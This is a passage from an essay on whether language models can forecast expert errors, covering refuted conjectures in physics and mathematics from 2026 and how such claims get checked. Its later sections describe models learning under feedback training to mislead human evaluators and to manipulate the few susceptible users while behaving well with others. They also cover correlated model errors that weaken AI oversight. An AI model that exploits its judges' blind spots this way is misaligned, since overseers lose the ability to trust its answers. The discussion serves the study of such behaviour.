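Calculating from the forces gives the same formula, which on a level floor reduces to the earlier result of one third of rω₀. On a slope that falls one metre for every ten metres of horizontal distance, the earlier disc, whose rim moves at 9 m/s, starts rolling at about 3.9 m/s if μ is 0.2 and at about 3.2 m/s if μ is 0.8. A physicist who remembered the solution to Singh's problem might wrongly say that friction has no effect. The professors who expected more friction to mean a lower speed would be right about the slope, though wasted energy alone doesn't explain the lower speed.

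Researchers have already automated this kind of verification in several fields by checking proofs in Lean, running programs and simulating worlds. For a physics problem, a simulation would be a useful check on the derivation, because a model could repeat its mistake in a second derivation.

Boden's two kinds of newness require different amounts of searching for earlier publications. Slipping and rolling on a slope is a standard topic in mechanics, so the disc problem is unlikely to be new to the field, but it could still test the intuition of experts who haven't seen it. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model with web access to look for published versions of the submissions in TasteVal, and the same method could work for problems. But if the model misses a paper, an old idea will look new, so a specialist should check the most promising cases.

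The missing step is testing the problems on experts. The judges in Agarwal and colleagues' study assessed findings from datasets, not problems with a provable answer.

It would make sense to start with a small group. Five experts could try each of 100 candidate problems, and the researchers could keep those on which at least four experts gave the wrong answer that the model had predicted. But some problems would pass by luck. If every expert had a 30% chance of giving the predicted wrong answer to each problem, about three of the 100 would pass, even though most experts would not make the predicted mistake on any given one. The researchers would therefore need to test the problems that passed on a new group of experts.

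Using published conjectures avoids some of this work. If experts have already said in print that they expect a conjecture to be true, and a model refutes it, researchers don't need a new survey to show what the experts believed.

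## Research cases of 2026 in which an expert belief proved false

In 2026, researchers working with language models refuted several published expert claims, one in particle physics and the others in mathematics. What each case shows about models depends on what the experts believed, who chose that belief as the target, what the model contributed and how people checked the result. The choice of target matters most here, because a model that refutes a claim someone gave it has solved a problem but hasn't forecast an expert error. To do that, it must also pick the claim out of a large literature as likely to be false.

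### A gluon amplitude that textbooks set to zero

Gluons carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate a number called a scattering amplitude to find out how likely gluons are to interact in a particular way. The amplitude depends on each gluon's helicity, which is positive or negative according to which way the gluon spins about its direction of motion.

Physicists usually start at "tree level", using only the simplest diagrams of an interaction, which contain no loops. If two gluons have negative helicity and all the others positive, the tree-level amplitude is a single term for any number of gluons. If only one has negative helicity, textbook arguments suggest that the amplitude is zero. Physicists had largely set this case aside, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026). In February, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) showed in *Single-minus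 gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that there are exceptions.

The textbook argument is a constraint argument based on counting. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, which describes how its field oscillates. The amplitude is a sum of products, and in each product every polarisation vector must multiply either another polarisation vector or a momentum. These momenta come from the points in the diagram where gluons meet, and each product has at most n − 2 of them.

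The polarisation vectors depend on a "reference spinor", a pair of numbers that physicists can choose freely because it does not affect the final amplitude. Some choices make the product of any two polarisation vectors zero. Each vector must then be multiplied by a momentum, but each term has n vectors and at most n − 2 momenta. With five gluons, for example, there are five vectors and at most three momenta. At least one vector is always left without a momentum, so every term is zero.

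The argument that the amplitude is zero relies on a choice of reference spinor that isn't always available. Two spinors describe the momentum of a massless particle, and we can write them as (1, z) and ω(1, z̃), where ω sets the scale. Physicists use the spinor of gluon 1, the negative-helicity gluon, as the reference for all the others. The polarisation vector of gluon a then has z₁ − zₐ in its denominator, so it is undefined if z₁ and zₐ are equal. Guevara and colleagues call the momenta half-collinear when all the z values are equal but the z̃ values are free to differ, and they found that the amplitude can be nonzero in this case.

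No real collision has half-collinear momenta. In ordinary spacetime, z̃ is the complex conjugate of z, so gluons with the same z also have the same z̃ and all travel in the same direction. Gluons with the same z can have different z̃ only if their momenta are complex or if they are in Klein space, a mathematical spacetime with two time and two space dimensions. Theorists use both as tools for studying amplitudes.

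Even in Klein space, the amplitude is zero unless the alignment is exact. Guevara and colleagues separate the factor that enforces the alignment from the rest, which they call the stripped amplitude. For four gluons it is

½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄),

where each s is +1 or −1, depending on the z̃ values and scales of the two gluons. The result can therefore only be 1, 0 or −1. The corresponding expression for six gluons has 32 terms.

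The experts' argument is correct for generic momenta, but some of them mistakenly stated the conclusion without that condition. GPT-5.6-Sol made much the same mistake with the exploding shell when it used an argument that holds only while all the fragments are in the air. Some physicists already knew of an exception, the amplitude for three gluons, and the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed told OpenAI that he had been curious about these processes since he came across them about fifteen years earlier.

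Specialists can still use the old rule for most purposes. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (Miller, August 2026) lists the amplitudes with one negative helicity as zero except in the three-particle case. In a footnote, Miller accepts the new result and explains that these amplitudes are nonzero on a restricted set of momenta.

### Who saw the loophole

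The models' main contribution was a formula for any number of gluons. According to OpenAI, physicists had worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, and the resulting expressions were very complicated. GPT-5.2 Pro greatly simplified them for a special case, in which one negative-helicity gluon decays into positive-helicity ones. It then found a pattern and proposed a general formula. An internal version of GPT-5.2 reached the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours.

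The physicists checked the formula by hand with a standard method that builds large amplitudes out of smaller ones. They also confirmed that it has several properties any such amplitude must have, such as behaving correctly when the energy of one gluon approaches zero. Guevara and colleagues say that none of these properties is obvious from the formula.

By this account, people probably found the expert error before GPT-5.2 Pro solved the hard problem that rested on it. They are unlikely to have calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons if they still expected them to vanish, and OpenAI credits the model only with the steps that came afterwards.

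The sequel, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026), extends the result to gravitons, the particles thought to carry gravity. The division of labour is less clear in this paper, which states that the two models "played a significant role at all stages". It uses the same loophole, which was already known by then.

The graviton paper also describes a clue that something was wrong. In a simplified theory called self-dual gravity, tree amplitudes are supposed to contain the same information as the solutions of the classical equations. Roger Penrose showed half a century ago that these solutions are rich and complicated, which is hard to reconcile with some physicists' claim that all the tree amplitudes for more than three gravitons were zero. A model trained on most of a field's literature might find other pairs of accepted claims that seem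 to conflict, and this would be a way to look for expert errors without surveying experts.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row, one unit apart, give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős showed that a finer grid gives more pairs. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains that in a grid with a spacing of 1/5, a point not near the edge is one unit away from 12 others instead of four. This is because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². With a spacing of 1/√65, the point is one unit away from 16 others, since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

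Erdős obtained about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, by adjusting the spacing as the grid grows. The term C/log log n shrinks very slowly towards zero as n increases. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any positive ε, however small, the number of pairs stays below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

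In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model constructed arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at unit distance, for a fixed positive δ and infinitely many values of n. It did not calculate δ. Alon, Bloom and colleagues simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* and obtained a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which Will Sawin later raised to 0.014.

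Experiments with small sets of points would not have suggested this. Even with Sawin's value of δ, n^δ reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹. Understanding AI shows an arrangement of 1,345 points that resembles the new ones. It has 5,916 unit distances, fewer than the 7,632 in a square grid of 1,296 points.

### How the construction works

Erdős's grid consists of Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi with a and b whole numbers and i the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes can be factored further in this system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has an absolute value of 1, so two points that differ by this number are one unit apart. Combining several primes gives more such numbers but with larger denominators, so the grid must be finer and needs more points to cover the same area. Because of this trade-off, Erdős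 gained only a little.

The model kept the set of primes fixed and changed the number system instead. In a suitable system of degree 2f (the Gaussian integers have degree 2), a prime can split into f pairs of factors. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations for every prime, and the denominator does not grow. Not every combination gives a usable number, but enough do if the number system does not become too sparse as f increases. Number theorists have known since the 1960s that infinite sequences of such systems exist.

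The numbers in one of these systems form a grid in 2f-dimensional space. The construction projects the grid points in a bounded region onto a plane. Many pairs of these points differ by one of the special numbers, so their projections are exactly one unit apart.

The number of points and the number of pairs both grow exponentially with f, but the number of pairs grows faster. Suppose, using invented figures, that there were n = 100^f points and 110^f pairs. Since log 110/log 100 is about 1.02, there would be about n^1.02 pairs for every value of f. The real exponent is much closer to 1, but any fixed exponent above 1 is enough to refute the conjecture.

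### Why few people looked for a counterexample

Erdős believed his conjecture for the rest of his life, and most experts agreed with him. The nine mathematicians who simplified the proof each added their own remarks, and several discuss why nobody had found the counterexample. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, thinks that four unlikely things had to coincide. A good mathematician had to

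- spend a lot of time on the problem,
- seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often said it was true,
- believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and
- know enough of the relevant number theory to see that existing results would complete the argument.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. A related result had persuaded him that it was true. There are about n²/2 pairs of points, so if no single distance could occur much more than n times, as the conjecture implies, there would have to be nearly n different distances. Larry Guth and Nets Katz have proved that there are at least about n/log n. Because this consequence of the conjecture was known to be true, Gowers expected that someone would eventually prove the conjecture itself, although a false conjecture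 can also have true consequences.

Another reason for experts' confidence was work, mentioned by OpenAI, showing that the conjecture holds, in some sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Ordinary distance turned out to be an exception because it is closely connected to number systems such as the Gaussian integers. As with gluons, experts had good evidence about the generic case, but the claim failed in a special case with additional structure. A model could look for other accepted claims that rest on arguments about generic objects.

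Someone who did look for a counterexample could easily have given up. The natural first step is to replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed number system and let the set of points grow. Sawin explains that every such system gives exactly Erdős's result, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. The improvement appears only when the degree of the system increases while the region stays the same size. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using systems of bounded degree. He had also thought of letting the degree increase, but found this daunting because the approach takes a long time and often fails.

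Mathematicians had considered the problem for nearly 80 years, and the conjecture had some real evidence behind it, so this belief was not a snap judgement like the ones Singh recorded. But it affected where they looked. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the nine of them would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to search for one and they had spent as much time on it as they spent studying the model's proof. Nobody had a reason to do that while the conjecture seemed true.

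Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how many hints an expert would need to find it. His first hint for this problem is to look for a counterexample. He argues that when experts don't expect a counterexample, this hint is worth more than the one bit needed to choose between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample. In information theory, learning that something is true is worth −log₂ p bits to someone who gave it probability p, so the hint would be worth four bits to an expert who thought there was one chance in 16 that the conjecture was false. A model that could reliably give this hint would help experts even if it could not find the counterexample itself.

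Some evidence for this came after the announcement. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Bloom, Sawin and others used similar techniques to settle another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom, who had already thought about the problem quite a bit, said that people try harder once they know something might be possible. Understanding AI reports that GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, could also disprove the unit distance conjecture when given a small hint.

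### What the model was asked to do

OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems and did not single out this conjecture. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, says that Chen "simply gave GPT the problem". Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the team asked the model whether Erdős was right.

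None of these accounts mention anyone telling the model to look for a counterexample, so it seems to have chosen that direction itself. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, read the published version of its chain of thought and found that a significant majority of it consisted of attempts to construct one. Many attempts failed before one succeeded. *The Verification Problem* (Korbonits, 2026) describes several of the failures, including an arrangement based on a high-dimensional cube and another based on powers of (3 + 4i)/5.

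This is the best evidence in any of the 2026 cases that a model doubted an expert belief, but it has two weaknesses. First, outsiders saw only an edited version of the reasoning, so they cannot tell how much the model considered a proof before it turned to counterexamples. Second, the model may just prefer constructions. Shankar suggests this as one explanation, along with good intuition and a willingness to try unlikely approaches. A mathematician might also look for a counterexample because a single construction would settle the matter, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

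To separate these explanations, researchers could add, as controls, conjectures that were later proved and whose proofs the model had not seen.

The result is not in doubt. OpenAI first asked specialists to check it, including Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory and was soon convinced. The nine mathematicians then wrote a version of the proof only a few pages long, which was much easier for others to verify. According to an OpenAI chart cited by Understanding AI, the model solves the problem only about half the time, even with the largest computing budget.

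### The Jacobian conjecture

The easiest counterexample to check appeared in July and concerns polynomial maps, which send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the original coordinates. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it magnifies volume near a point, and is negative where the map reverses orientation. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map can be undone locally, because nearby points go to different places.

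The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a 1939 paper by Ott-Heinrich Keller, is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. Such a map would then never send two different points to the same place. The one-variable case is easy to prove, because a polynomial with a constant, nonzero derivative has the form ax + b.

With three variables the conjecture is false. A search with Claude Fable 5 led to the map F that sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

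- F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0):

| Point | 1 + xy | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 1 | −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −1/2 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −1/2 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

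A computer algebra program can confirm the determinant in an instant. It is also possible to do this by hand, in a way that explains why several points go to the same place. Suppose that F sends (x, y, z) to (p, q, r) and that x is not zero. Then the number τ = −y − 1/x is a root of the cubic polynomial

g(T) = ½rT³ + T² + ½qT + p,

and the slope of g at that root is m = 1/x. The reverse also holds. Every root τ at which the slope m isn't zero gives a point that F sends to (p, q, r), with x = 1/m, y = −τ − m, and the value of z that makes F₃ equal to r.

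A cubic usually has three different roots over the complex numbers, so F usually sends three points to the same place. For (−1/4, 0, 0), the T³ term is missing and the polynomial is T² − 1/4, which has only two roots. These are 1/2 and −1/2, with slopes 1 and −1, and they give the second and third points in the table. The point with x = 0 takes the place of the third root.

To find the determinant, we can use τ, m and r as intermediate coordinates. Solving g(τ) = 0 and g′(τ) = m for p and q gives

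p = rτ³ + τ² − mτ and q = 2m − 3rτ² − 4τ.

The determinant of the map from (τ, m, r) to (p, q, r) is −2m, and the determinant of the map from (τ, m, r) to (x, y, z) is m. Dividing the first by the second gives a determinant of −2 for F wherever x isn't zero. Since F's determinant is a polynomial, it must also be −2 where x = 0.

Adding further variables that F leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in any higher dimension. The map doesn't settle the conjecture for two variables.

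It is less clear what experts believed about the Jacobian conjecture than in the unit distance case. Arno van den Essen, who wrote a well-known book about the conjecture, titled a 1997 paper *To believe or not to believe*, so an expert could openly doubt it long before 2026. The counterexample is therefore weaker evidence that experts shared a wrong intuition. Stephen Smale had also included the conjecture in his 1998 list of problems for the next century, so a model did not have to discover that it was worth testing.

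Two smaller refutations also date from July. One is of the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, which is about networks that carry goods from one source to several customers. According to the conjecture, any plan that splits deliveries between routes can be replaced by one that sends each delivery along a single route, costs no more, and increases the load on any link by at most the size of the largest delivery. Specialists had good reason to take it seriously, because the version without costs has been proved.

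The conjecture Graffiti 284 came from Graffiti, a program that the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s to generate conjectures, many of them about graphs (networks of points and lines). Its refutation is evidence about expert intuition only if experts had come to believe the conjecture.

### Who chose the targets

The three main cases compare as follows:

| | Gluons | Unit distances | Jacobian conjecture |
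|---|---|---|---|
| What experts believed | Tree amplitudes with one negative helicity vanish, apart from the case of three gluons | No arrangement does essentially better than a grid | Opinion was divided |
| Who chose the target | Almost certainly the physicists | Erdős posed the problem, and OpenAI included it in a test set | Keller posed the problem, and it had long been famous |
| What the model supplied | A general formula and its proof | The decision to look for a counterexample, the construction and the proof | Help in finding the map |
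| How people checked the result | By hand, with a standard recursion and several known properties | Specialists read the proof and wrote a shorter one | Anyone can calculate three values and a determinant |

People had singled out each of these beliefs, or at least written it down as an open question, before a model refuted it. The cases are therefore mainly evidence that models can solve problems people have already identified, and none shows a model finding a belief that nobody had thought to question. The unit distance case may include some prediction of expert error, since the model mostly worked on the assumption that Erdős was wrong.

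Published conjectures are also an unusual kind of expert belief, because mathematicians label them as unproved and collect them in lists. A company can therefore give a model hundreds at once. Litt points out that the best autonomous results in mathematics have come from models attempting whole lists of problems and solving some of them. No such list included the professors' beliefs about the spinning wheel or the unstated condition in the gluon argument. Errors like these are harder to find because someone must first notice that there is a claim to test.

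Announcements of successes also leave out the failures. Wood warns that the unit distance result does not show how often models have wrongly claimed a proof, and readers cannot tell from the announcements how many true conjectures a model tried to refute. Suppose a company gives a model 500 conjectures, five of which are false and have a counterexample the model could find, and the model refutes three. The three announcements would look the same whether the model had put equal effort into all 500 or had identified the five as doubtful at the start. Distinguishing these cases would require a record, made before the model began work, of which conjectures it doubted.

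## Checking a claim that the experts are wrong

Most of what experts believe is true, so a model that flags their beliefs as false will often be wrong. Whether checking the flagged beliefs is worth a researcher's time depends on how many expert beliefs are false, how often the model flags true ones, and how much work each check takes.

### What a list of doubts is worth

Suppose that 1% of 1,000 expert beliefs are false, and that a model flags 80% of the false ones and only 5% of the true ones. It flags 8 of the 10 false beliefs, but also about 50 of the 990 true ones. Only 8 of its 58 flags are therefore right:

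P(false | flagged) = (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14.

Such a list could still save a lot of work. If each check takes a day, researchers would find eight errors in 58 days, whereas checking all 1,000 beliefs would take 1,000 days and find ten. But if each check takes a specialist six months, the list would require 29 years of work, and nobody will finish it. If a computer can do each check in a minute, checking the false alarms takes less than an hour.

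A model can make its flags easier to check by attaching a demonstration to each one. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fitted into a single social media post, and Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that its brevity made it easy for other mathematicians to verify. Suppose the model supplies a sound demonstration for all eight correct flags and an unsound one for each false alarm, and the check passes one unsound demonstration in fifty. About one false alarm then survives, so 8 of the remaining 9 flags are right.

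Without demonstrations, it is hard to know which flags on the list to check first. The models in SciPredict gave confidence ratings that hardly tracked their accuracy, so sorting by such ratings would not put the best flags first. Experts can't safely skim the list for plausible entries either, because they find the eight false beliefs convincing and are likely to dismiss the correct flags along with the false alarms.

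The share of false beliefs matters as much as the model's skill. With the same model, 1,000 beliefs would give these results:

| False beliefs | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

Even ten in a thousand may be too high an estimate of how many claims in physics textbooks are false. Open conjectures are different because nobody has proved them. A large release of mathematical results in October 2026 gives a rough idea of how many might be false.

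### Four thousand problems

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Unusually, the company also said how many problems it had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the number as about 4,000, so the model produced something worth publishing on about 9% of them. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

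When OpenAI released an earlier set of ten results in August, outsiders had only rumours about how many problems it had tried. A user of the mathematical social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that it was about 500. That would be a success rate of 2%, but nobody has confirmed the number.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results. Some of the other results may also be refutations, since a general argument can disprove a claim without a counterexample. The 78 are 21% of the problems on which the model made progress and about 2% of those it tried. If the problems it made progress on were typical, about a fifth of open conjectures would be false, and the last row of the table would apply. They probably aren't typical, because refuting a conjecture takes only one counterexample, while proving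 it requires covering every case. Some of the 4,000 problems may also have asked for a number or a method rather than whether a conjecture is true.

Also, not every counterexample corrects an expert's mistake. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, includes the result that Borsuk's conjecture fails in nine dimensions. According to the conjecture, we can cut any bounded shape in n-dimensional space into n + 1 pieces of smaller diameter. Mathematicians have known since 1993 that the conjecture fails in some much higher dimensions, so the new result extends an existing refutation.

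The counterexamples to Sidorenko's conjecture are a better candidate for an expert error. The conjecture is, roughly, that no network has fewer copies of a bipartite pattern than a random network with the same share of links. A bipartite pattern is one whose points form two groups, with links only between the groups. Mathematicians had proved the conjecture for many of these patterns, so they had good reason to expect it to hold for the rest. Similar partial evidence had supported the unit distance conjecture.

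OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch reports that all three failed because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues add that 14 more had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. Three withdrawals out of 722 reflects only what people found in a day, so it can't be used as an error rate. The sign error does show how one mistake can spread through papers that build on one another, so a reviewer should start with the results that others depend on.

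Computer-checked proofs reduce the work of checking a claim. By Leech and colleagues' count, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI says it will add more as it obtains them. The catalogue quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

The release doesn't test error forecasting, because OpenAI did not publish a list of the conjectures that the model doubted before it started work.

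### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

A Lean proof shows that the statement as written follows from the axioms. Someone still has to confirm that this statement is the one mathematicians meant, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had done so for the October results. People had already argued about this for one of the ten August results.

The result concerns groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. From any group, mathematicians can build a larger object called its group von Neumann algebra. Different groups sometimes have the same algebra. For example, the two-digit binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one group if we add them with carrying and drop any third digit, so that 01 + 01 = 10, and another if we add them without carrying, so that 01 + 01 = 00. The groups are different because every number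 added to itself gives 00 in the second but not in the first. But both have the same algebra, which amounts to lists of four complex numbers that we add and multiply entry by entry.

Around 1980, Alain Connes conjectured that such a loss of information is impossible for groups with two properties:

- The group is ICC, meaning that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. A conjugate of x is what we get by undoing some operation g, then doing x, then doing g again.
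- It has Kazhdan's property (T). Roughly, whenever the group acts on a space of vectors and almost fixes some direction, it also fixes some direction exactly.

The two binary groups don't contradict the conjecture, because a group with four elements can't be ICC. OpenAI announced a disproof in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, along with a Lean proof that the model wrote after producing the argument. Zhou (2026) explains in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* that the disproof builds on the same difference in carrying. It attaches two different collections of number-like elements to one outer group. Every element of the first collection gives zero when added to itself, while the second contains elements that give zero only when four copies of them are added together. Weisstein adds in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* that the construction gives infinitely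 many different groups with the same algebra.

J. L. Nielsen published an objection almost at once. 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, an article in Chinese, gives a detailed account of it. After tracing the 37,000 lines of Lean code, Nielsen argued that one of the groups has neither of the required properties. He offered three possible explanations:

- The code's version of property (T) does not match Kazhdan's definition.
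- The proof covers only part of the group, although the code applies it to the whole.
- The group in the code is not the one in OpenAI's written description.

Nielsen had not established from the code whether the second group was ICC, and conceded that the code might prove it. In a post of 13 September, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted Nielsen's abstract, in which he calls the disproof invalid and the conjecture still open. Nielsen also says there that he had formalised both objections in Lean.

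Lean had therefore accepted code from both sides. If Lean is sound, it can't accept proofs both that a group is ICC and that it isn't, so at least one side's formal statement must have described something other than the group in dispute. Someone had to read the definitions to find out which, because running the program again would not reveal it.

The conjecture is false regardless of the answer about OpenAI's code. Zhou found a different counterexample with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary proof by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement on 1 August. Zhou's paper also describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties. A third pair appears in *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, an undated manuscript on Anthropic's website. Weisstein's reference entry now describes the conjecture as disproved.

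The Anthropic manuscript also shows why the ICC property requires care. Nielsen had objected that the code's lemmas about it covered a transformed version of the group, not the original, which he said had central elements. A central element commutes with every other element, so its only conjugate is itself. A group with a central element other than the identity therefore can't be ICC.

One of the manuscript's groups combines shifts of a four-dimensional grid with certain matrices. The matrix −I, which reverses every direction, commutes with all the other matrices but not with the shifts. If we shift a point x by −m, reverse it and shift it by m, we get −x + 2m, which is a reversal followed by a shift of 2m. This is different for every m, so −I has infinitely many conjugates. A reviewer who examined only the matrices would mistake −I for a central element and wrongly conclude that the group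 fails the test.

The case is weaker evidence that experts had been wrong. Zhou writes that mathematicians had come to regard the original conjecture as too broad and now distinguish it from a narrower version about a class of groups called higher-rank lattices. The counterexamples do not settle that narrower version.

### When reviewers share the mistake

Mathematicians could use proofs to settle the argument about Connes's conjecture. People often judge a model's answers with weaker evidence, and companies use those judgements to train models. If reviewers share a mistaken intuition, consulting more reviewers makes the problem worse.

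Suppose that five reviewers independently decide whether an answer is correct, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which happens with probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

On a problem that misleads most reviewers, each might be right only 20% of the time. Swapping 0.8 and 0.2 in the formula gives about a 6% chance that the majority is right. With 15 reviewers, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time on the ordinary problem and 0.4% of the time on the misleading one.

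Agreement among reviewers doesn't help identify a misleading problem either. All five agree about a third of the time on both problems, but when they do agree on the misleading one, they are nearly always wrong. A panel's average score can hide these errors. If one problem in ten is misleading, moving from one reviewer to five raises overall accuracy from 74% to 85% but lowers accuracy on the misleading problems from 20% to 6%.

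Now suppose that a company trains a model on the panel's verdicts, with a reward of 1 for each answer the majority approves. On a misleading problem with two possible answers, the panel approves the correct answer 6% of the time and the tempting one 94% of the time. If the model gives the correct answer with probability q, its expected reward is

0.06q + 0.94(1 − q) = 0.94 − 0.88q,

which is highest when q is zero. A model that always answered correctly would earn an average of 0.85 over all the problems. One that gave whichever answer the reviewers were likely to believe would earn 0.94. The training therefore rewards a model for forecasting the reviewers' errors, but the model earns that reward by repeating the errors.

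Whether a model learns to do this is an empirical question. If misleading problems are rare and have little in common, training might teach it to answer correctly instead. But in experiments, models have learned to exploit people's judgement.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people approve of. They then gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers by 24.1% on questions about a long text and by 18.3% on programming problems. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote for them.

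These evaluators were short of time and did not necessarily share a mistaken intuition, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with experts on the wheel problem. A later study more directly addresses the worry that a model will learn where its judges are weak. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them, and behaved well with everyone else. A model could in principle single out misleading problems in the same way, though a gullible user may be easier to recognise than a physicist's blind spot.

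### Models that make the same mistakes

Replacing human reviewers with several models would help if the models made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

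Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for the models' accuracy. They also found that models acting as judges give higher scores to answers from models similar to themselves. A model may therefore approve a mistaken claim because it makes the same mistake as the claim's author.

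A majority vote among models is less reliable when they share blind spots. If five models are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong 6% of the time. But if half of each model's errors come from a common blind spot, all five are wrong together on 10% of problems and make independent mistakes on the rest. The majority is then wrong 11% of the time, and adding more models cannot bring this below 10%.

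Models and people sometimes make different mistakes. A model misread an easy picture of a drone and a boat that most students understood, and models have little trouble with exponential growth, which often misleads people. A panel of both may therefore do better than a panel of either alone, provided that the people give their verdicts before they see the model's. The experiment on probability problems showed that a model is more likely to agree with a person's wrong answer if it is shown that answer first.

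### Critics and debates

A model can help a person judge a claim by pointing out faults or arguing for one side, instead of voting on it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise computer programs. Reviewers preferred its criticisms of naturally occurring errors to people's 63% of the time. The model also reported faults that did not exist, though less often when a person worked with it.

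In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about texts that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

Those judges had no particular reason to expect the wrong answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant, because some of its participants started with mistaken beliefs. Participants judged claims about COVID-19 and the climate after hearing either a debate or a single adviser. Debate improved accuracy by up to 15.2% among people with mainstream views, but by only 4.7% among sceptical people who had initially misjudged the claims. Debate seems to help least when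 the judge starts out wrong, as an expert with a mistaken intuition would.

Constraint arguments might suit debates better than claims about public health do, because they are short and a judge can check each step. On the wheel problem, one model could argue that friction has no torque about the landing point. Its opponent could reply that the floor exerts a torque on the wheel. This is true for torque about the wheel's centre, and it was enough to make one of Singh's professors drop the right method. Researchers could easily try this debate on physicists.

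### Testing a conserved quantity

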